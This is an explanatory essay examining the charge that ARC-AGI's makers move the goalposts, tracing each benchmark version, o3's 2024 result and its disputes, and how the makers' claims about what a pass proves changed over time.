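# The charge that ARC-AGI's makers move the goalposts with each new version

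## The ARC-AGI benchmark and the accusation against its makers

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence (AI). Its designers look for tasks that ordinary people can solve without training but the best AI systems of the day cannot. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the tests, runs a yearly competition on them and publishes the scores of commercial models. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By November 2026 the best AI systems scored above 95% on all three.

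The makers, Chollet and the foundation, do not treat high scores as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general learning ability of a person. When a model first came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026, they called it a milestone but not AGI, and said they were already exploring what the next benchmarks should test. Critics call this moving the goalposts, because each time a system passes, the makers introduce a harder test and still say AGI has not been reached.

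### What the tests ask of a solver

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives one more input grid and has to build the matching output, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, in ten colours, and only an exactly correct answer counts. In an example from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a red shape slides towards a blue one and stops when they touch. The solver has to infer this rule from the pairs alone. Since every task is different, a rule worked out on one is of little direct use on the next.

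ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but requires more steps of reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) describes tasks in which several rules interact, context determines how a rule applies, or a shape stands for something beyond its own pattern. According to the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs about 30 seconds for an average task in the first version and about 300 seconds for one in the second.

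The third version is a set of small video games, which the makers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, each turn, presses one of up to five keys, undoes an action, or clicks a cell. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The environment labelled tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played it in a set-up that let the model write and run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules of combat, then a model of how the patrols move, and it checked its predictions against the screen. Human players had no such tools and had to do the equivalent in their heads. Across all the candidate environments, people who succeeded took a median of 8.1 minutes. The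 score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a player who finishes but wastes many actions scores low.

All three versions are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have at birth or acquire very early. It includes some elementary geometry and the understanding that objects persist and collide, that small quantities can be compared, and that certain things pursue goals. The tasks contain no words and no facts about the world. The makers chose this design because a model trained on most of the internet would otherwise start with an advantage unrelated to how well it learns.

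### What the makers mean by intelligence and by AGI

That reason comes from Chollet's definition. He calls the intelligence of a system "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and he adjusts it for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from those it practised on. If two systems reach the same level at a game after the same amount of practice, the one that started with less built-in knowledge is more intelligent by this definition.

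Skill alone is therefore very weak evidence of intelligence. A developer with unlimited training data can "buy", in Chollet's word, as much skill at a given task as he likes, and that skill reflects the data. For the same reason, the foundation rejects a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

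ARC-AGI's makers have defined AGI in more than one way. In the 2026 paper, AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The announcement of ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier gave a more practical definition, that AGI has arrived when nobody at the foundation can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This differs slightly from the 2026 definition because it depends on the result of a search, and so partly on who is searching and how hard they look. The makers call whatever still separates current AI from human-level general intelligence the "residual gap", and they say the purpose of the series is to measure it.

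Not everyone accepts the underlying idea. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper written as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, raises the more specific worry that the makers have tied general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. If that is right, a perfect score was never good evidence of AGI. The makers would then be correct not to call a system with a perfect score AGI, but the reason would be a flaw in their benchmark.

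### How long each version lasted

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. There is no agreed threshold, so the table below uses 85%, which the foundation required for the grand prize in its competitions on the first two versions. The prize rules also limited computing power, so a commercial model can pass 85% on the foundation's leaderboard without winning the prize.

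| Version | Released | Best AI score at release | Effectively saturated (above 85%) | Time elapsed | Best score, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | None measured; 20% in the first competition, 2020 | 87%, December 2024 (o3-preview) | About 5 years 1 month | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% measured, about 4% estimated | 89.2%, by June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | At most 15 months | 95.8% |
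| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 99.9%, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Just over 5 months | 100% |

Chollet reported no machine score in 2019, but wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the tasks. The 20% figure comes from ARC Prize's history of its competitions. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the best AI score as 0.26%, and the April revision of the technical paper gives 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores in the last column and the date for ARC-AGI-2 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, where the newest entry is from 20 November 2026.

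The 87% score on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* calls the first effective solution, came from a single experimental OpenAI model that was very expensive to run. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) therefore described the first benchmark as "approaching saturation" rather than saturated. It is now saturated, with ten entries on the results page, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scoring exactly 98.5%.

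GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that feeds a model the task and manages its memory. It reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Its best score on the same day was 62.7% with the plain harness that the foundation uses to compare all companies' models on equal terms. The near-perfect scores on the results page appear to come from the harness with OpenAI's memory features, so they do not show whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated under the plain one.

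Even so, the intervals shrink from five years to about one year to five months. Greater effort explains some of this. The first competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes, while by 2026 the four leading AI companies were all reporting ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their models. A test will be solved sooner when the richest laboratories in the world work on it than when a few hundred hobbyist teams compete for a small prize. But the shrinking intervals help explain why the accusation is persuasive, since two successors a year apart begin to look like a habit, while one that arrives after five years looks like maintenance.

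### What moving the goalposts is

Moving the goalposts is a fault in argument. Suppose a person says that a machine able to do X would be intelligent. When a machine does X, he substitutes a stricter standard and still asserts that the machine is not intelligent. Doing both is a fault because, by naming X, he made a kind of promise about what would change his mind, and he has broken it without saying so. Openly retracting the standard is different, since people may discover that a test was worse than they had thought, and saying this plainly is how they correct the mistake. However, anyone who makes this discovery after every pass will attract suspicion.

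Announcing a new and harder test is not in itself a fault. *PotARCin* (2026), a study by researchers outside the foundation of whether models really acquire the rules behind ARC-AGI-1, treats it as a matter of course that the near-saturation of the first version motivated the later ones. A school does its pupils no wrong by setting a second-year examination for those who passed the first year's, but it would wrong them if it had promised a diploma for passing the first and then withheld it until they passed the second. The charge against ARC-AGI's makers therefore depends on whether they made a similar promise about an earlier version.

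The charge is somewhat ironic, because people once liked ARC for setting a fixed target. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a write-up of Chollet's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, records that Patel was pleased to find a sceptic of language models who had drawn a line in the sand instead of moving the goalposts. Language models were still struggling on the test then.

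The complaint is much older than ARC. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a pattern now called the AI effect, in which critics responded whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, by saying that this was not really thinking. Chollet rejected the complaint in 2019. He argued that when a person plays chess well, we rightly infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program gets its skill from its programmers, so in his view its play shows their intelligence. He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the task of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

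This is a good defence of people who were unimpressed by chess programs, but it does not apply as easily to ARC. Chollet designed ARC to test learning, as far as he could, where earlier benchmarks had tested skill, so he cannot dismiss a high score on it the way he dismisses a chess victory. He needs a further reason, such as that the systems found a shortcut or that ARC tested only part of what he cared about. The same paper leaves room for such reasons by calling ARC "a work in progress", listing its weaknesses and promising refinements.

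### Two accusations under one name

People who say that the makers move the goalposts may mean either of two things. The first is that the makers acted unfairly by setting a standard and then, when AI systems met it, revising it to avoid conceding. This is a claim about history, so it can be checked against what the makers wrote before and after each result and what they changed in between. It could be true of some versions and not others.

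The other accusation is about the practice as a whole. Even if every revision was fair, a series that always continues may leave "AGI" impossible to confirm. The claim that AI has not reached it yet would be unfalsifiable, because no score would ever count against it. Some of the makers' own sentences encourage the suspicion. They write in the 2026 paper that the residual gap is "definitionally a moving target", and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a page from the preview of the third version, includes the line "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Others are already planning for a fourth version. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger sketch how their puzzle-solving program might extend to ARC-AGI-4, which they describe as a test of open-ended innovation.

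Either accusation could be true without the other. The makers could have acted fairly throughout and still be defending a claim that nothing could refute, or they could have cheated over one version while holding a view of AGI that some future result would disprove. Showing that they acted fairly therefore doesn't show that their claim can be tested, and critics and defenders of the benchmark argue about different things when they treat the two charges as one.

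The charge of unfairness has to be judged separately for each part of the benchmark, since its makers may have changed one part honestly and another not. They may have released a new version because a system had just beaten the old one. They may have changed what they say a pass would prove. They may have chosen the new tasks because current AI failed them, in which case they would have partly created the gap between people and machines. They may have raised the pass mark from solving a share of the puzzles to matching people in the number of actions used. The human baseline, the measured human performance to which they compare an AI's score, may have become more demanding. They may also have changed the test conditions, including the harness and the tools and computing power that they allow a model.

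## Whether ARC-AGI-2 was a reaction to o3

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 became the first AI system to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Three months later the makers released ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored about 3%. Anyone who knew only this would suspect that the makers wrote the new test because o3 had passed the old one. That suspicion is about timing, so documents from before and after o3's ARC-AGI-1 result can settle most of it.

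### The December 2024 result

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI gave the foundation early access to a version now called o3-preview, and on 20 December 2024 the two organisations presented its scores together at an OpenAI event.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the main test of o3, which used 100 tasks from the semi-private set, the hidden tasks that the foundation keeps for commercial models. OpenAI chose two settings. In the cheaper one, o3 worked through each task 6 times and scored 75.7%, within the $10,000 limit of the foundation's public leaderboard. In the more expensive one, it worked through each task 1,024 times, used about 172 times as much computing power, and scored 87.5%. On the 400 public tasks, it scored 82.8% in the cheaper setting and 91.5% in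 the more expensive one.

These scores were far above all earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2024*, the competition report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), lists a best score of 53.6% on the same hidden tasks, from an entry built specially for ARC. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1-preview had scored 18%, and its ordinary language model GPT-4o had scored 5%. In June 2024, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but one did so six months later.

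What the runs cost is uncertain, because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. The makers borrowed prices from other models, and their estimates moved a great deal:

- On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a figure of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks, or about $17 a task. The foundation's early estimate for the expensive setting was about $3,400 a task, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.
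- In March 2025 the foundation switched to the prices of o1-pro, a very expensive OpenAI model that Mike Knoop considered a closer match, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported. That raised the estimates roughly tenfold, to about $200 and $30,000 a task. (The makers' technical paper on the second version has $20,000 for the latter.)
- In December 2025 it switched again, to the price of o3-pro. Its page now gives $26 and $4,560 a task on the hidden set.

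At the March prices, even the cheaper run would have cost about $20,000 for the 100 hidden tasks, twice the limit it was supposed to have met. The makers had paid people roughly $5 a task for similar work, so a person was cheaper than o3 at all of these prices.

### The dispute over training

OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles, but gave no further details. Some readers objected that o3's score was therefore not comparable with those of models that had no such practice. They added that people had decided to give o3 this practice, whereas a generally intelligent system should be able to work out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle by itself.

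The reply was that almost every advance in machine learning involves new data or a change of method, so if this result needs a caveat, most others do too. The design of the benchmark supports the reply. Chollet and colleagues describe the public training tasks as a way to show the format and teach the core knowledge that the hidden tasks require. The leading contestants in their own competition had trained on much more. One collection available to contestants held 400,000 ARC-like puzzles, and the team with the highest score in 2024 had trained on the public evaluation tasks as well as on synthetic ones. By comparison, 300 puzzles is a modest number, if the training included no others.

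The objection has some force as a point about measurement. The makers admitted in December that they had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so they could not tell how much of the score came from it. ARC Prize's later *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also describes the training data differently, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could be read to include the public evaluation tasks. If it did include them, the scores of 82.8% and 91.5% on those tasks would partly reflect memorization. The scores on the hidden tasks would be more reliable, because OpenAI could not train on those tasks.

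### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize, the released model accepted images, used less computing power per question and was tuned for chat. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data from the internet probably included some. Because so much had changed at once, the released model's lower scores cannot show how much training on ARC tasks had helped the earlier model.

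| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, cheaper setting | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| o3-preview, expensive setting | 87.5% | up to 15–20% (estimate) |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3.0% |
| Average human test-taker | 64.2% | 60% |

The foundation also tested the released model at high effort but could not score it properly, because it answered only 37 of the 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones, so the foundation left the result off its leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reasonably concluded that people should treat scores from unreleased models with caution.

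The public never got to use the model that beat ARC-AGI-1, and the o3 that went on sale would not have beaten the test at any setting the foundation could score. The makers could not have known this when they launched the second version in March, but it weakens the claim that machines had comfortably passed the first test by then.

### Those who declared o3 to be AGI

The best-known declaration that o3 was AGI came on the day of its release, when the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He invited readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He granted that simple questions could still trick it,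 and said he did not mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, was more hesitant. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that, given the problems of definition, he did not know whether o3 was AGI, and as suggesting the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others.

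ARC-AGI-2 cannot have been a response to Cowen's acceptance of the result, because it had been public for more than three weeks when he wrote. Nor was he relying on ARC. He dismissed benchmarks ("blah blah blah") and said that he knew AGI when he saw it. He can't be accused of moving the goalposts because he set no explicit standard, but without one nobody else can check his verdict.

### When the makers planned a second version

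Chollet already planned to revise ARC when he introduced it in 2019. His paper that year listed five weaknesses of the benchmark. He had no measure of how much generalization each task demanded, and nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. The scoring was all or nothing, and he was unsure that the tasks captured innate human knowledge correctly. The most relevant weakness here is that ARC had only 1,000 tasks, some of which overlapped, so a program might find a shortcut that solved them without intelligence. He proposed to run public competitions, in which any shortcut "should arise quickly", and to keep adding new tasks. He also argued that a benchmark of this kind needs a constant supply of substantially new tasks, because it is supposed to test systems on problems that their developers have not seen either.

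The shortcut arose quickly. Brute-force program search dominated the first competition, in 2020. An entrant lists elementary operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping or filling a shape, and the computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into its output. It then applies that combination to the test grid. The winner solved 20% of the hidden tasks this way, but across all the entries, 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team. Chollet and colleagues therefore thought that a large fraction of the benchmark carried no useful signal about progress towards AGI.

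The 49% slightly overstates what brute force could score. A single program made from all the entries would still have to pick the right answer from the different teams' guesses, and the best brute-force entry on record, years later, reached 40%. Even 40% is a lot on a test meant to detect intelligence, since nobody regards brute force as intelligent.

The makers date the start of work on a replacement to "late 2021" in their technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* and to 2022 in their post on the o3 result. Both dates come from interested parties writing afterwards, so they would not persuade a suspicious reader on their own. Better evidence comes from *What is ARC?*, a page by Lab42, the Swiss group that ran ARC competitions with Chollet in 2022 and 2023. The page is undated, but it treats 2023 as the present and puts the best score at around 30%. In it, Lab42 asks the public to submit puzzles for "ARC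 2", a larger and more varied set in which no type of task would appear twice, and announces a yearly competition on the new set. At that point no AI system was close to passing ARC, and o3 did not exist.

The plan on that page differs from how ARC-AGI-2 was eventually made. Lab42 wanted a huge community to write the tasks, whereas the foundation's staff and partners wrote most of the new ones and added unused tasks from earlier rounds. Lab42 justified its plan by saying that ARC 1 was repetitive, and did not mention brute force. So the page proves only that there was an intention to replace the benchmark, and not anything about the particular tasks released in 2025.

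Chollet and colleagues published their report on the 2024 competition in early December, about two weeks before the o3 announcement. It describes ARC-AGI-1 as unbeaten "by a considerable margin" but also lists the benchmark's flaws. Besides the 49%, the same 100 hidden tasks had been used in four competitions, and organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them to contestants. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, so contestants could have tuned their programs to those tasks without meaning to. The makers also suspected that the public and hidden tasks were not equally hard for people, which makes scores on them difficult to compare. To fix these problems, they wrote, they were "actively working on ARC-AGI-2" and intended to launch it with the 2025 competition.

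Chollet and the foundation may have known something about o3 by early December, because he had advance access to the results, as Willison noted, and the foundation needed some time to run the tests. But the report argues that five months of competition with a $600,000 prize was strong evidence that no solution yet existed, which would have been a strange claim to publish if they already had o3's scores. The 2023 appeal for tasks could not have been a reaction to o3.

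The usual charge about timing, that the makers decided on ARC-AGI-2 because o3 had beaten the first version, is hard to maintain. They had announced a second version while machines were still failing the first, named flaws that had nothing to do with o3, and given a launch window that they then kept.

The makers' own account doesn't quite fit the dates. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper lists the limitations of the first version and says that work on the second began in late 2021 "in response to these limitations". Some of those limitations did not yet exist in 2021, when only one of the four competitions had been held and most of the 10,000 scores were still to come. The makers probably began with one or two concerns and added others later. They also left the hidden tasks unchanged for four years after the 2020 competition had exposed the brute-force problem. A critic may fairly say that they tolerated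 the flaw as long as scores stayed low. The fairest reply is that they had already committed in print to fixing it before scores rose.

### What the makers predicted for o3

In the post of 20 December, the makers wrote that early data suggested the coming benchmark might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. At the launch in March, ARC Prize gave narrower estimates of about 4% for the cheaper setting and perhaps 15–20% for the expensive one, which cost thousands of dollars a task. It based these on ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into the new version, for which it already had o3-preview's answers.

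The later results fit the forecast but do not really test it. The released o3 scored 3.0% at medium effort (2.9% in the first announcement), against 60% for the average human test-taker. The technical paper treats any score under 5% as noise, so o3's score was effectively zero. But the forecast was about the o3 preview at its high-compute setting, and the foundation tested a different model with less computing power. The forecast was also about a smart person, while the 60% is an average over members of the public. The two human figures are consistent only if smart people do much better than average.

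Another reason the forecast is weak evidence about o3 is that the makers were still writing the test, and could have changed the questions if o3 had done well on the draft. The forecast is more useful as evidence about timing, because it shows that by 20 December enough of ARC-AGI-2 existed for the makers to try to estimate o3's score on it.

The second version was also hard for programs other than o3. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 17% on the first version and 1.6% on the second, while the 2024 competition winner fell from 56% to 2.5%. The makers had complained before o3 that the first version was vulnerable to brute-force search, and the new tasks seem to have fixed that flaw.

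### What o3 may have changed

ARC-AGI-2 was planned before o3, but there are good grounds for thinking that o3 changed the plan. In the December post, ARC Prize published o3's attempts at the public tasks and asked readers to study the roughly 9% it could not solve. Among other things, it asked which attributes they would target in new tasks "to make them easier or harder for o3". Three months later, the changes listed in the launch post included new tasks designed, after study, to challenge AI reasoning systems. ARC Prize thanked members of its community for helping with that analysis.

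o3-preview, the strongest reasoning model anyone had tested, very likely played some part in this study. The foundation could examine the model's recorded failures, but it probably could not screen the finished tasks against the model itself, since in March it was still waiting for access to o3 and had to estimate the preview's score from old tasks. The description of a Machine Learning Street Talk episode with Chollet and Knoop, published on launch day, goes further, calling the tasks "adversarially selected so that frontier reasoning models can't solve them". Those are the show's words, and they concern reasoning models in general. Judging how far such selection went, and whether it matters, requires examining the tasks rather than the date.

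The human testing does not show how much changed either. The foundation held three sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, so human testers saw the first candidate tasks before the o3 announcement, and testing continued after the launch. Comparing the November drafts with the final set would show which tasks the makers added or dropped after 20 December. Without that comparison, one can say only that o3 probably influenced some of the new tasks and that the project did not depend on it.

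Contestants have a better complaint about the change of version than OpenAI does. In 2024 the foundation promised to run the contest every year until somebody beat the benchmark. Nobody won that year's grand prize, and the best eligible entry scored 53.5%. In 2025 the foundation raised the prize from $600,000 to $700,000 but replaced the dataset, so a team that had spent a year reaching about 50% was back at about 3%. Although the makers had given notice of the new dataset before o3, and a competition may change its rules from one year to the next, the target did change for these teams before anyone had reached it.

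o3's influence is clearest in the launch announcement. ARC Prize opened it with the claim that ARC-AGI-2 "challenges test-time reasoning", the ability behind o3's score, and presented the benchmark as a challenge to "the new frontier". It credited o3-preview with taking AI from zero to one in fluid intelligence, then immediately described what such systems still lacked. The older and better justification, the removal of brute-forced tasks, appeared further down in a list of changes. When the foundation introduced the *ARC-AGI-2* paper in May, it again opened with recent AI progress, which it said required finer-grained benchmarks. Readers of these announcements would naturally take ARC-AGI-2 for a response to o3, because the makers largely advertised it as one.

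## What passing the test was said to prove, before and after each result

The makers were already saying that solving the benchmark would not prove AGI before OpenAI solved it, although people in online discussions often say they began only afterward. On 11 June 2024, the day the million-dollar ARC Prize opened and six months before o3's result, Chollet said in Patel's interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* that a solution would not necessarily be AGI. ARC Prize (2024) made the same point in writing the next day. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, one of the designers repeated it about the third version while every model still scored under 1%.

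| Date | Who said it | What they said about a pass | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Chollet | A human-level solver's scope would be "close to that of human cognition" | Before any pass |
| 11 June 2024 | Chollet, to Patel | "I don't think it's necessarily going to be in and of itself AGI" | Before any pass |
| 12 June 2024 | ARC Prize | "necessary, but not sufficient, for real-world AGI" | Before any pass |
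| 20 December 2024 | ARC Prize | "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" | The day of o3's result on version 1 |
| 6 January 2025 | Chollet, on Bluesky | It "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" | 17 days after o3's result |
| 24 March 2025 | ARC Prize | Beating version 1 shows "a binary level of fluid intelligence" | Launch of version 2 |
| 2026 | Lukas Donkers, to Push to Talk | "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI" | Before version 3 fell |
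| September 2026 | ARC Prize | "we are not claiming that it is AGI" | After GPT-6 Astra's result on version 3 |

Since June 2024, ARC-AGI's makers have given the same answer to whether passing the test would amount to AGI, but their account of what else it would show has changed. In 2019, Chollet thought that a system that could solve the test at a human level would have nearly the range of human thought. In January 2025, he said that passing revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

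### A test that can refute AGI but not confirm it

Calling ARC-AGI "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI means that a system that fails the test is not AGI, but one that passes may not be AGI either. Airlines use eye tests in the same way, since a candidate must pass one to become a pilot but can pass without knowing how to fly. The makers can therefore release a harder test after every pass without contradicting themselves, as long as they never presented an earlier one as sufficient.

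Strictly speaking, then, a pass proves nothing about AGI. It can still be evidence. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a system is AGI, and let q be the probability that a system which is not AGI would pass anyway. If every AGI passes, the probability that a system which has passed is AGI is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is 1%. If one in a hundred lesser systems could pass, a pass raises the probability to about 50%. If one in ten could, it rises to about 9%, and if nine in ten could, it barely rises. These numbers are only illustrations, but two people can agree that passing is necessary but not sufficient and still disagree widely about how much a pass should raise the probability.

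I think much of the quarrel over ARC-AGI is really about q.

When ARC Prize (2024) announced the competition, it called the benchmark "impossible for modern AI" and said that only new architectures or algorithms would let machines learn new skills. A reader who believed this would have thought a system that wasn't close to AGI was very unlikely to pass, and would have taken the first pass as strong evidence of AGI or something near it. After o3 passed, the makers spoke as if such a system had always been likely to pass.

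The other half of the claim, that any AGI must pass the test, also needs a qualification. In the foundation's later testing, the average person scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, below the 85% that counted as beating it. If ordinary people have general intelligence, a score below 85% cannot show that a machine lacks it. The makers can answer that AGI, as they define it, must be able to learn whatever any human can, and that nearly every task was solved by at least one person on their human panel. That makes the claim consistent, but it sets the bar for AGI above the ability of the average person who took the test.

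### What Chollet expected of a solver in 2019

In the 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI by showing it a handful of examples. He said it would handle a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He expected this breadth because people's scores on similar-looking intelligence tests predict how well they do at many other kinds of mental work. He also reasoned that a solver would start from the same core knowledge as people, so it should be useful over much the same range of tasks.

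Neither reason applies well to o3. The first depends on a correlation among people, which may not hold among machines. The second applies to a solver built on core knowledge, but OpenAI trained its models on vast amounts of human writing. So o3 could pass without being the kind of solver Chollet had in mind.

He had also called the claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hopes of Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who in 1973 expected progress in chess to lead to broad cognitive abilities. He added that progress on ARC would validate or invalidate his claims, in effect warning that a pass might discredit the test instead of vindicating the system.

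The paper also gives a technical reason why a pass could not mean general intelligence. Chollet distinguished three kinds of generalization: local, which is coping with new examples of a familiar task; broad, which is flexibility across related tasks; and extreme, which he equated with general intelligence. He designed ARC to measure the broad kind and said it did not measure the extreme kind. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), written before the prize, likewise presents ARC as a benchmark for broad generalization that might do for that field what the ImageNet dataset did for image recognition.

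But Chollet writes in the abstract that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", and in the chapter that presents the dataset he calls it a benchmark for the kind of general intelligence he has just defined. A careful reader and a hasty one could take different ideas from the paper about what a perfect score would mean.

### The prize and the new name

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* still called the benchmark ARC in February 2024, but by the launch of the prize that June, it was ARC-AGI. The dataset's web address ended in "ARC" in Chollet's paper and in "ARC-AGI" by September 2024, when *On a measure of intelligence* cited it. The makers now use the longer name for the 2019 benchmark too. ARC Prize's history of the series says Chollet introduced the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence" in 2019, although the last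 four words were not in the name then. The abstract of *ARC-AGI-2* also gives the longer name.

A new name had a practical use, because another benchmark, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is also called ARC. But almost any suffix would have distinguished the two, and the makers' choice of "AGI" suggests to a casual reader that whoever passes the test has AGI.

The advertising also tied the benchmark closely to AGI. The June announcement called it "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence" and invited entrants to make "the first significant leap towards AGI in years". By the autumn, ARC Prize's home page described it as "the only formal benchmark of AGI". ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) said the makers had started from the hypothesis that AGI needs new ideas and had staked over a million dollars on proving it wrong. That makes most sense if winning the prize would come close to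 unlocking AGI.

Many people immediately understood it that way. In its update the day after the launch, ARC Prize answered the complaint that a million dollars was a tiny reward for discovering AGI. It said that it was a non-profit and that a modest sum could draw a lot of attention, but it did not dispute that the winner would have discovered AGI. It used the words "necessary, but not sufficient" further down, when answering people who thought that beating the puzzles didn't matter.

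Journalists also adopted the stronger reading. TechCrunch's *A test for AGI is closer to being solved* (2024) introduced the benchmark as a well-known test for AGI, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* discussed it under the heading "The ARC Test for AGI". After o3's result, an article reposted as Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* called the benchmark's name misleading and noted that some people had equated passing with solving AGI.

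Taken individually, most of the makers' statements are consistent with their caveat, since a benchmark can measure progress towards AGI without a top score amounting to AGI. But the critics are right about the overall impression, because the name appears wherever anybody mentions the benchmark, while the caveat appeared in an interview and in a reply to objections. The makers said openly that they wanted publicity, and putting "AGI" in the name was a good way to get it.

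Some critics rejected the test altogether. The day after the launch, the computer scientist John Sowa called it a "phony competition" in a reply in Park's discussion thread *Arc Prize for AGI* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to compare intelligence even among humans and other animals, and that such tests measure only the ability to take tests. If he is right, neither passing nor failing proves anything about intelligence, and the makers would lose the part of their argument they rely on most, which is about failure.

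### What a pass meant once o3 had passed

The makers gave o3 more credit than the goalpost charge would suggest. Earlier that December, as TechCrunch reported, they had blamed rising contest scores on flaws in the benchmark. They could have explained o3's result the same way, but ARC Prize called it "a genuine breakthrough" and said the system could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

This was a real concession from Chollet. In June he had described language models as "an off-ramp on the path to AGI". When Patel asked what would change his mind, he said that if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new, he would consider it to be on the path to AGI. He also said he would want to know how any high score was achieved. Six months later he said publicly that o3 could adapt in this way. He attributed its success to searching through chains of reasoning, not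 to scaling up ordinary language models. That explanation fits what he said in June, before the result, when he named the lack of learning during the test as the main weakness of language models.

The makers denied that o3 was AGI because it failed "on some very easy tasks". This is a fair reason if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, since it rests on evidence other than the pass. But it is hard to reconcile with the June publicity. The announcement said that a solution would "at a minimum" allow programs to generalize "perfectly and reliably", and an update the next day said that it would also cure the unreliability of existing AI, including hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods). The makers could argue that o3 was not a solution in the required sense, because they kept the prize open for an efficient system whose code anyone could use. But ARC Prize's own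 page on ARC-AGI-1 calls o3's result the first effective solution, and if that description is right, the promise of perfect generalization was wrong.

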